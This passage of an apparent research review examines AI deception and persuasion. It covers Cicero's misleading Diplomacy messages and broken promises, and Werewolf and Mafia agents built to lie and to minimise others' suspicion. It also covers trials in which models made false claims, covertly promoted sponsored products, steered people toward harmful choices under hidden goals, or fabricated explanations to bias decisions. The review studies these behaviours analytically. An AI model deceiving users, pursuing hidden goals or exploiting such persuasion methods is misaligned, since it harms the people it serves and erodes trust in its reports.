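These messages were false or misleading, and they are hard to reconcile with a claim by one of Cicero's developers, quoted by Park and colleagues, that it would "never intentionally backstab" an ally. It is less clear that Cicero calculated that lying would help it. The planner supplied Cicero's intended orders only for the current turn. The intent for later turns came from a model that imitates people, so a promise about next year reflected what a person might say in that position, not a plan. In a small test, the filter for messages that contradicted the intent caught only 65% of them. A promise that matched the plan when Cicero wrote it could also be out of date one message later.

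The planned orders behind the message to England would show which of these happened, but a transcript contains only the messages. The mention of a girlfriend was almost certainly an imitation of human small talk, since the planner worked only with orders and could not calculate the value of mentioning one.

Part of the disagreement is about what "deception" means. Park and colleagues define it as systematically causing false beliefs to achieve something other than the truth, which requires no intention. Meta's claim is mostly about whether Cicero's messages matched its plans at the time. A player who means every promise but often changes plans could fit both descriptions, and their allies would be no better off than if the player had lied. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a 2025 review, repeats the reading of the North Sea case as premeditated deception. But a few striking transcripts are not enough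 to establish how often Cicero misled people, or whether it did so more than people mislead each other.

### Turning messages into promises and suggestions

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tried to count. They also asked whether Cicero won through its moves or its messages, which makes theirs the most useful study of the program for this question.

To compare what players wrote with what they did, the researchers translated messages into abstract meaning representation, a notation that records who does what to whom. Suppose England writes to Germany, "I will support you there," meaning Sweden. Translating this means working out which English fleet would give the support and which German fleet would receive it, and neither is in the text. Annotators who could see the map, the date and the players translated 8,878 messages or parts of messages by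 hand. About half contained nothing about moves, and most of the others left something out, such as a unit's location. A program trained on these examples scored 66.6 out of 100 for agreement with the human translations, up from 22.8 before training.

The researchers could then define two events in terms of orders:

broken promise: an order the sender promised is missing from the sender's final orders

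successful persuasion: an order the sender suggested is in the recipient's final orders, but was not in the orders the recipient had planned before they talked

Germany breaks a promise if it agrees to move to Sweden but attacks Norway instead. England has persuaded Germany if Germany had planned to enter the North Sea but goes to Sweden at England's suggestion. The researchers took Cicero's planned orders from its internal records and asked people to enter theirs before each round of negotiation.

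### Games without people

In the first experiment, seven copies of Cicero played 180 games against each other. Only three copies in each game could send messages. They wrote normally in a third of the games, could send only messages about moves in another third, and sent random messages taken from old games in the rest.

Messages about moves worked best, adding an average of 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 0.9). Playing France, the easiest power, added 2.8 centres compared with playing Russia, an average one (interval 2.0 to 3.6). Wongkamjan and colleagues note that the choice of power mattered 14 times as much as the best form of communication, which they take as support for their hypothesis that Cicero's results are due to tactics.

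The comparison supports a weaker conclusion than that. France's advantage comes from where it starts on the map. Every copy of Cicero used the same planner, so the experiment did not vary the quality of the strategy. It also compared sensible messages with nonsense rather than silence, and nonsense may itself do some harm. An effect of 0.9 centres, the upper end of the interval, would not be trivial in a game where the average player holds fewer than five.

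The largest gap is that Cicero played all 180 games against itself, with no human players. A message affects Cicero only so far as it changes the orders Cicero predicts. Cicero cannot feel flattered, bear a grudge or become attached to an ally, so these games could not show whether it is very good at charming people.

### Games with people

In the second experiment, 69 human players took part in 24 games, with two to four people in each and Cicero in the other seats. Some people played more than once. The researchers told them in advance that they would face a computer. People marked each message they sent as true, false or neutral, noted whether they suspected each message they received was a lie, and guessed which opponents were Cicero.

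Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. It filled 99 of the 168 seats, so if every seat had been equally likely to win, it would have won about 14 games, and 20 or more only about once in a hundred such series. Comparing players of the same power gives a better idea of the gap. Cicero finished with an average of 7.9 centres as Austria, and people finished with 1.0. For Turkey the averages were 6.9 and 1.1, and for Italy they were almost level at 4.1 and 3.9.

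People broke more promises than Cicero did, and persuaded each other far more successfully:

| Sender and recipient | Broken promises, per message | Success rate of persuasion attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Person to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to person | 0.76% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.57% | 7.0% |

About 8% of messages from either kind of player attempted persuasion.

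Although Cicero broke fewer promises, people trusted it less. They suspected a lie in 14.4% of the messages they received from Cicero and 7.1% of those from other people. They were also bad at spotting lies from each other. Recipients caught only five of the 45 messages that senders marked as lies to another person, and wrongly suspected 157 others. Wongkamjan and colleagues count 273 deliberate lies to Cicero, about 5% of the messages people sent it, compared with 2% of the messages they sent each other.

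The researchers conclude that people can reliably identify Cicero, but the final score in their test is weak evidence that players could tell which opponents were machines. They used an F-score, which combines the share of a player's accusations that were right with the share of the bots that the player found. The score rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 at the end, and players clearly grew more confident that they were facing machines. However, about two-thirds of each person's opponents were Cicero. If the score measures detection of Cicero rather than of humans, a player who accused all six opponents would also have scored close to 0.8.

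### Did Cicero win by strategy?

Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that Cicero relies on strategy and has not mastered communication. This is plausible because Cicero outscored people while persuading them half as often as they persuaded each other, which would be odd if persuasion were its main strength. But the measurements do not rule out considerable influence of other kinds.

The first problem is that the software that detected broken promises made many errors. When experts checked about 4,800 messages, only 20 of the 39 it had flagged were real cases, and it had missed eight. It confused a conditional promise with an unconditional one, and sometimes invented a move when a player had written only "Sure." If it misread people's loose phrasing more often than Cicero's talk of specific moves, it would have exaggerated how often people broke their word. The persuasion detector was more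 accurate, and about 81% of its cases were correct.

A deeper problem is that the study counts a message as persuasion only if the recipient changes an order. Suppose Turkey plans to leave its border with Austria undefended, begins to have doubts, and receives a friendly message from Austria that settles them. Turkey's orders stay the same, so the message doesn't count, though it may have decided the game. Trust built over several turns goes unrecorded for the same reason. The software also looked back only one message and could not handle alliances. When a human playing Italy assured Cicero, playing Turkey, that they could work together and then betrayed it, the software detected nothing.

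Good advice also counts as persuasion under this definition. In a test game against one of its developers, Cicero, playing France, tried to get Turkey to give up its claim to Tunis. Turkey objected that the alternatives were impossible to capture. Cicero laid out a sequence of moves that would capture Rome, and Turkey agreed. Cicero influenced the other player through talk, but it did so by giving a reason, so this would not count as manipulation under most of the definitions discussed earlier.

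The people in these games knew machines were present and distrusted them. Cicero's success rate of 10.9% might have been higher in the original league, where nobody was wary of machines.

The obvious test would be to stop Cicero from chatting with players. Wongkamjan and colleagues proposed, as future work, five to ten games in which people would face a Cicero that could send only information about moves. That is too few games to detect anything but a very large change in its win rate.

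In *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues, 2024), the same group used Cicero to advise 41 people in 12 games. Each turn, the software randomly gave each player suggested moves, suggested messages, both or neither. Players gained the most centres when they saw both, and slightly more than usual when they saw only moves. Results were worse when they saw only messages. Beginners accepted a third of the suggested moves but only 6% of the suggested messages.

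This fits the view that Cicero's strength lay in its plans, and that its messages helped mainly when they came with a plan, but the effects were small. Players formally accepted few of the suggested messages, though many of the messages they wrote themselves were close variations on the suggestions. The study did not measure how those messages affected the people who received them.

Cicero's planner also turned out to be good at spotting human lies. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, used its estimates of future reward to calculate three numbers for a proposal:

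- bait: how much the recipient would gain by going along with it if the proposer kept the promise
- switch: how much worse off the recipient would be if the proposer broke it
- edge: how much the proposer would gain if the recipient went along with it

A classifier that combined these numbers with the text was correct about 95% of the time when it flagged a message as a lie. A small language model given the message and the board flagged nearly half of all messages as lies.

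A program that can estimate bait, switch and edge could use the same calculation to search for the false promise that would gain it the most. Cicero already had the parts needed for this search, but its developers did not build it. Its modest record of deception is therefore partly a result of their choices and does not show how well such a planner could deceive.

### Werewolf and Mafia

A win in Diplomacy could always be due to better tactics. Werewolf and Mafia, which have nearly the same rules, involve much less calculation. A few players are secretly werewolves, or mafia members, and know who their partners are. Each day, everyone discusses who they might be and votes somebody out, and each night the secret team removes one of the other players. Some players have special powers, such as the seer, who can check another player's identity. The majority wins by voting out the whole secret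 team, whose members survive by lying.

In *Time to Talk* (Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky, 2025), a small language model joined 21 games of Mafia with a total of 64 people. One part of the system decided when to speak and another wrote the message. The players who talked most were the most likely to be voted out, so the system nudged the model to speak about as often as everyone else. It also delayed each message by one second per word to imitate typing.

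The model won about as often as people did, but this is weak evidence of skill because it was one of about eight players and shared its result with its team. After each game, 59.6% of people correctly identified it, compared with about 15% expected from random guessing. Eckhaus and colleagues nevertheless present this as a sign that people struggle to detect it.

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *MultiMind*, built something closer to a machine for managing suspicion. Their agent plays a five-player version of Werewolf with a single night. A network estimates how strongly each player suspects every other player, using what they have said and, for people, the emotions that other software reads in their faces and voices. Before the agent speaks, a search tries combinations of up to three claims, such as accusing one player or supporting another, together with an emotion to display. It picks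 the combination that minimises

total suspicion = the sum, over all other players, of the probability each assigns to the agent being a werewolf

The network learned from 5,000 games between language models. For games against people, the researchers trained it further on 184 human games. It is a full opponent model that predicts beliefs, so it targets what people think more directly than any other system described so far.

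Eight volunteers each played ten games as the only person among four AI players. The agent won 42.2% of its games and the people won 40.0% of theirs. With so few games, a gap of two points could easily be due to chance. When the agent was in the game, the person voted against it 19% of the time. An average opponent would have received 25% of the person's votes, so the agent may have been slightly better than others at avoiding suspicion.

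*Multi-agent KTO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the strongest results against people. The researchers first trained a model to imitate 331 games in which experienced Werewolf players had written down the reasoning behind their decisions, as well as strategy guides that included advice on how a werewolf can pose as the seer. The model then played against a varied group of other models, and the training rewarded individual choices, such as a speech that did not get the speaker voted out. The researchers avoided pure self-play because it had produced rigid strategies.

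Fourteen people who had each played more than a thousand games then played against the model. When it controlled one team and people controlled the other, it won seven of ten games as the werewolves and five of ten as the villagers. The 95% interval for its overall win rate of 60% runs from about 39% to 78%, so the model may have been better or worse than its opponents. In 30 games with mixed teams, its win rate was 61.8%, compared with an average of 54% for the people. People who had to label every other player as human or AI were right about this model 48.9% of the time and about GPT-4o 76.6% of the time.

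This model can evidently compete with experienced players in a game that depends on lying. But Ye and colleagues did not test which part of its play made it competitive. It could have won by deducing roles from contradictions in what others said, by keeping its own story consistent, or by using special roles well. It also controlled all three werewolves when it played that side against people, which may have made coordination easier.

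### From playing models to playing people

Most tests of language models in these games involve no people. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) compares 16 models at Diplomacy, *WOLF* (2025) ran 100 simulated games of Werewolf, and the Werewolf games in *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models* (2026) have eight model players each. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) compares how well models and people lie, but its judge is GPT-4-Turbo, which reads the transcript afterwards and guesses who belonged to the mafia. Fooling this judge doesn't show that a model fooled the other players.

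Two of the systems above played under both conditions:

| System | With models only | With people |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' agent | Won 49.8%; the next best agent won 42.3% | Won 42.2%; the next best agent won 40.6% |
| Ye and colleagues' model | Won 61% on average | Won 12 of 20 against a human team |

Ye and colleagues' model appeared to keep its success rate, though they tested it in only 20 games. Zhang and colleagues' agent still ranked first, but its lead shrank from 7.5 points to 1.6. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on human games made the agent better at deceiving people and slightly worse against machines. To check this, they would need to test both versions against people, but they tested only one, and four of the five players in those games were models.

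In other cases, success has not carried over to play with people. The clearest case is the self-play Diplomacy algorithm that did badly among people. In *RuleSmith* (2026), people won 55 of 60 games of a two-sided strategy game against agents running on a very small model, and 48 of 60 against agents running on a larger one. That game involves no negotiation, so the result is only a general warning that success may not carry over.

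Models also judge messages differently from people. The small language model in *Should I Trust You?* labeled nearly half of all Diplomacy messages deceptive, while people in Wongkamjan's games suspected 7% to 14%. The tasks were not identical, but the gap is large, and a lie that works on one audience may fail on the other. Games between models could therefore understate or overstate how much talk can achieve against people. Cicero persuaded people more often than it persuaded copies of itself, and people persuaded other people more than twice as often as they persuaded Cicero, so games between copies of Cicero would understate it. Games between models would overstate it if a trick worked only because both models had learned from similar text.

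An opponent-swap test for talk would need the same system to play many games against people and against models that win as often as those people do. Some of the people would need to be unaware that a machine was playing. Researchers would also have to remove the system's predictions of what others believe without changing its strategy. Zhang and colleagues' agent would suit this well, because a separate network makes those predictions. They replaced that network with a general language model, which performed about as well with the same amount of search, but they tested it only in games against other agents.

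The systems that have played people are also old. Cicero dates from 2022, and the Mafia player ran on a model with eight billion parameters. Hackenburg and colleagues found that newer AI is more persuasive than skilled people in conversations outside games, so we can't infer from Cicero's low success rate what a current model could do in the same game.

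## What this implies about AI persuasion outside games

Cicero persuaded people about half as often as they persuaded each other, but its language model had learned to imitate human messages, and its training never rewarded it for changing anyone's mind. The history of chess gives a reason to expect more from systems that are trained to persuade. Chess programs went from weak to expert to better than any human, and their progress did not slow at human level. If persuasion also improves with practice, a machine with enough practice should surpass the best human persuaders. *AI is not normal technology* draws a similar parallel with chess to dispute Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's prediction that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

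The analogy with games is weakest in training. AlphaZero knew the exact rules of chess and played 44 million games, each with an indisputable result. Conversation has no such rules, and a persuader may not learn for weeks whether somebody really changed their mind. Conversations in the largest trial of political persuasion so far averaged nine minutes, so 44 million of them would take about 750 years of people's time. *Slightly super persuasion will do* suggests that reinforcement learning, or training by reward, could improve persuasion, but that feedback is slow. It also suggests that the human mind was heavily optimised for persuasion, unlike for mathematics, so humans may be harder to beat at persuasion.

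A persuader also needs to predict a particular person. The Leela odds bots do well by learning the habits of chess players in general, but two people who hold the same opinion may hold it for different reasons. A person can end a conversation, ask a friend or look something up, whereas a chess player who walks away loses. *Levels of superpersuasion* sets out a scale of possible abilities and expresses doubt that any exceed those of a charismatic leader who could tailor the message to each listener or talk to huge numbers of people at once.

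The usual reply is that chatbots have enough conversations to provide the feedback. Hundreds of millions of people talk to them every week, many at the same time, so 750 years of talk could pass in days. A company could record which replies came before a purchase or a change of view. It could also have a model practise without people, as the odds bots do. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, turned records of people persuading each other into a training environment, and reinforcement learning made even small models significantly more persuasive in it. But skill gained without people may not work on them, as was the case with the self-play Diplomacy programs.

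In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) trained a network on feedback from 56,283 conversations with real people to predict how much each possible reply would change the listener's opinion. The persuading model then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest prediction. In chess terms, this is a one-move search with a model of the opponent. The method raised the average change in opinion by 2.3 percentage points for two openly available models, and made the smaller one at least as persuasive as a much larger version of GPT-4o. It added only about 0.6 points for models that their developers had already trained extensively. So feedback helps even with far fewer conversations than AlphaZero had games, but the gains have been modest.

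### Persuading with facts

That experiment was part of a series in which 76,977 British adults talked with 19 models about 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers randomly assigned the model one of eight strategies, which lets us compare argument with psychological technique.

Models told to use facts and evidence changed opinions by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques from the psychology of persuasion did worse than that basic instruction: moral reframing, which fits an argument to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which relies on listening and sharing experiences. The number of checkable claims in a conversation explained an estimated 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between the experiment's conditions.

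Fact-checking software rated 81% of all claims as accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would change opinions by 15.9 points, and about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

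The false claims seem to have been a by-product of making many claims quickly. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model that has to produce 25 claims in a few minutes probably runs out of good ones and starts adding false ones.

### Against debaters and canvassers

The 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with skilled people. Across four experiments, 6,923 people had 18,978 text conversations, without being told whether their partner was human. The first three measured opinions on ten British policies:

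| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. No human persuader had an estimated effect as large as the average for AI.

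The researchers then closed a channel, in the sense used earlier for games, by holding the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length. Without those limits, the AI wrote 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. With them, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6), and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

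This test suggests that the AI's advantage comes from the speed and volume of its output rather than from a special understanding of people. Similarly, a chess engine that beats a grandmaster only when it can search faster is better at chess in one sense, but it has no hidden knowledge of the grandmaster's mind. The coaching results also fit this explanation. Debaters could study the AI's replies and see what it would have said at any point in their own conversations, which could teach them a trick but not how to type 294 words in a second. Afterwards they made 54% more claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could have been chance.

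It is less clear whether this counts as persuading by better argument. Hackenburg and colleagues give three possible reasons why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add a little weight, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to this listener. In both cases the listener is responding to what the claims mean. But people may instead treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case without weighing any of them, and a persuader who relied on that would be exploiting a mental shortcut. Researchers could test this by padding half the conversations with true but irrelevant claims. If the padding worked as well as relevant claims did, the effect would come from the number of claims alone.

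The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether the listener thought their partner had lied or made things up. These listeners had no way to check a statistic within the chat, whereas a chess player who falls for an unsound attack can find the refutation on the board.

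When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. The AI's effect didn't disappear sooner than the human one. Since opinions that people adopt without much thought tend to fade faster, this is evidence that the AI didn't win by overwhelming people's judgement, but it is weak evidence because both remaining effects were so small.

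In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a chat on an unrelated topic, talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. The AI had instructions to explain what a donation achieves. About four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

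### Information about the listener

The closest counterpart to an opponent model is personalisation, in which the persuader adapts to what it knows about one listener. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate another person or GPT-4 for ten minutes. In half the debates, the opponent received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

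With this information, GPT-4 raised the odds of greater agreement by 81% compared with a human opponent who had no such information. That means it was more persuasive 64% of the time, leaving out ties. Without the information, it raised the odds by 22%, which could have been chance. Human debaters given the same information did no better than those without it.

*Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reports a calculation error in the experiment's published article, which had said that personalisation made a significant difference. The direct comparison shows that GPT-4 had 49% higher odds of persuading its opponent with personal information than without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −3% to 128%, so the effect could be large or absent.

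The much larger political trials from 2025 suggest that personalisation makes AI only slightly more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tried three ways of personalising, including training on people's demographics and stated reasons, and the average gain was 0.43 points. Six facts about a person may make a poor opponent model. A chatbot that remembered years of someone's conversations would have a far better one, but these trials didn't test how much more persuasive that would make it.

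### Arguing for the wrong answer

Political questions rarely have a correct answer, so it is hard to tell whether a person who changed their mind reasoned well. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using a quiz. In the study, 888 people answered ten two-option questions and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, and others chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human who earned a bonus for success. For each question, the persuader had instructions to argue for either the right answer or the wrong one.

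People who worked alone got 70% right. When the persuader argued for the truth, accuracy rose to 82% with Claude and 78% with a person. When the persuader argued for the wrong answer, it fell to 55% with Claude and 62% with a person. Better information may explain the gains, but it can't explain why people ended up with more wrong answers and less money. This experiment comes closest to the prediction about people acting against their own interests. However, the human persuaders were paid online workers, not trained persuaders, and the trials with debaters and canvassers did not ask anyone to do something clearly against their interests.

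Claude's confident wording may have contributed to its lead. It used more words such as "completely" and "totally", and a statistical analysis linked this to about 1.5 points of its nearly eight-point lead in how often people followed the persuader. But in the 2026 political experiments, the AI used fewer such words than the human persuaders and still outperformed them.

The quiz takers also learned to resist Claude. Claude's lead over human persuaders was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about one point with each further question. The decline came from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. Quiz takers who stayed at least 80% confident of the right answer while Claude argued against it followed Claude 60% of the time afterward, down from 73%. Those who caught a human persuader in the same way did not become more resistant. In a follow-up with DeepSeek v3,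 the AI had no significant lead overall, but it was better than people at arguing for wrong answers. The human figures for that comparison came from the first study.

These people could rely only on their own knowledge, because the rules banned web searches and AI tools. Participants in some of the other trials faced similar restrictions. The restrictions make the results easier to interpret, but they also make a conversation more like a board game than it usually is.

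### Assistants with hidden goals

The persuaders described so far mostly argued openly for a position, but a shopping assistant can pretend to be neutral. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular readers to choose an e-book from a large catalogue and secretly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | People who chose one |
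|---|---|
| Search engine listed them near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot listed them first, in neutral words | 26.8% |
| Chatbot actively promoted them | 61.2% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot promoted them and hid the fact | 40.7% |

The sponsored books were selected at random, so they cannot have been better on average than the rest. The chatbot therefore did not persuade people by finding them better books. Only 22% of people noticed any bias when it actively promoted the sponsored books. That fell to 15% when it was told to hide the promotion, but the subtler messages also persuaded fewer people.

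The warning made no significant difference, as we would expect if people chose books they found appealing and didn't mind the sponsorship. Their later choices partly support this. People could swap their book for $1, and those the chatbot had persuaded kept it about as often as everyone else. When the researchers then revealed which books were sponsored, the share who wanted to keep theirs fell by about 5 percentage points. If manipulation means hidden influence, the covert chatbot manipulated its users, but most of them lost little by it.

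Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested higher, though imaginary, stakes in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*. They gave 233 people financial and emotional dilemmas, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Some talked to a neutral assistant, some to one with a hidden goal of promoting a harmful option, and some to one with the same hidden goal and a list of established psychological tactics.

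In the financial dilemmas, people switched to a harmful option in 61% of cases when the assistant had only a hidden goal, 60% when it also used the tactics, and 28% when it was neutral. (The abstract gives 62% for the hidden goal alone and 36% for the neutral assistant.) In the emotional dilemmas, the figures were 42%, 42% and 13%. The tactics did not raise these rates, but they may have made the hidden goal easier to notice. In the financial dilemmas, 29% of people mentioned signs of an ulterior motive when the assistant used the tactics, compared with 13% when it did not.

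*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) found something similar on a larger scale. In nine studies at Google DeepMind, 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India discussed public policy, investments or health supplements with Gemini 3 Pro, or read cards with one-sided information. The model had a covert goal in both versions of the conversation. In one, it was instructed to use manipulative techniques such as appeals to guilt or false urgency, and in the other, it was instructed not to deceive.

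In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative technique when it had manipulative instructions, compared with 8.8% when it did not. Yet the two versions were about equally effective at changing beliefs and behaviour in those conversations and in most of the investment comparisons. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion, and disparaging other groups with more. These correlations may not be causal, since a model may appeal to guilt when a conversation is already going badly. The model was most effective on investments, but on health, the version without manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs people already held.

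In these trials, deliberate psychological techniques added little to what a model achieved with a goal and something to say. Järviniemi likewise found that textbook biases helped little in Goofspiel. The influence can still be dishonest, because an assistant with a hidden goal chooses which facts to mention, and that choice can steer even a careful reasoner.

The theory behind Cheng and You's training environment, called Bayesian persuasion, explains how. Suppose a product suits 30% of buyers, and people buy only if the chance that it suits them is at least 50%. With no information, nobody buys, and with a perfect test, 30% do. Now suppose the seller designs a test that everyone passes if the product suits them, and that three in seven of the others pass too:

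share who pass = 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6

Half of the people who pass the test are suited to the product, which is enough for everyone who passes to buy it. The seller doubles sales even though the buyers know how the test works and reason perfectly. Like a balanced poker bluff, the test works without exploiting any human weakness. A real assistant has an easier task because its users don't know how it selects what to tell them.

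Teaching people how such systems work may help them resist persuasion. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who had played the part of a language model being trained had 42% lower odds of being persuaded by an AI afterwards. If half would otherwise have been persuaded, 42% lower odds would reduce that to about 37%. The result was only just statistically significant.

### Explanations fitted to the reader

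In the 2025 political trials, the network that predicted listeners' reactions tended to choose replies with more checkable claims, so we can't tell whether it was picking stronger arguments or exploiting people's weaknesses. Li and Yin's *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* uses predictions about people in a simpler setting, where the two explanations are easier to separate. Its method resembles that of Dezfouli and colleagues, who trained a machine on a network that imitated people's choices.

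With help from an AI, participants made yes-or-no judgements, such as whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year or would commit another crime. The AI recommended an answer and explained it by scoring how much each fact about the person had counted for or against that answer. Li and Yin first recorded how 42 to 80 people per task responded, then trained a small neural network that predicted their decisions correctly 65 to 79% of the time.

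The researchers then replaced the explanations with scores generated by a program. The program started from random scores and adjusted them step by step until the network predicted the decision the researchers wanted. The scores still had to add up in favour of the AI's actual recommendation, but they no longer described how the AI had reached it.

In one test, explanations were altered to make people judge men as high earners and women as low earners. People who saw them made less fair decisions about income and reoffending than people who saw standard explanations, by one of two fairness measures. They also made less fair decisions when spotting biased text, by the other measure. They rated the altered explanations just as transparent and useful as the standard ones. In another test, the program was set to steer people toward the decision most likely to be correct, and their accuracy improved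 in three of the four tasks.

The recommendations were the same whichever explanation people saw, so better advice cannot have caused the difference. The same method pushed decisions towards bias or accuracy depending on its target, which suggests that the predictions about people caused the effect. Of all the experiments outside games, this is the closest match to an engine that sets traps for human players. The explanations that improved decisions were as false as those that made decisions less fair, so the effect on people's reasoning and the harm to them need separate tests.

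### Rules and company policies

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish the harm in the process of manipulation, which undermines people's ability to reason, from any harmful outcome it may lead to. They note that the European Union's AI Act depends mainly on outcomes. Its Article 5 bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only if they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

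The text adopted in 2024 also covers purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that impair a person's ability to make an informed decision. It applies whether distorting someone's behaviour is the system's objective or merely its effect, so a regulator would not have to decide whether software can have intentions. A chatbot that secretly promotes a book probably does too little harm to fall under the ban, but one that used the same method to sell unaffordable loans might be covered. A rapid stream of mostly accurate claims would be harder to classify, because it informs people and may also overwhelm them.

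OpenAI's policy has focused more on how people use its models. In April 2025 the company removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, which links dangerous abilities to required safeguards. It said it would address persuasion through rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. A limit on campaigning applies to honest and dishonest messages alike, so enforcing it doesn't require knowing how the persuasion works.

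Google DeepMind moved the other way in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its own Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches the threshold if it could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, and severe harm would be likely to result. The company used early results from Akbulut and colleagues' experiments in its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers counted everyone who changed their mind as a success, whether evidence or pressure persuaded them. They separately counted uses of eight manipulative techniques, including appeals to fear, false promises and pressure to conform, but not inaccurate or selective facts. A model that persuaded people with dozens of claims, a third of them false, could therefore score low on manipulation.
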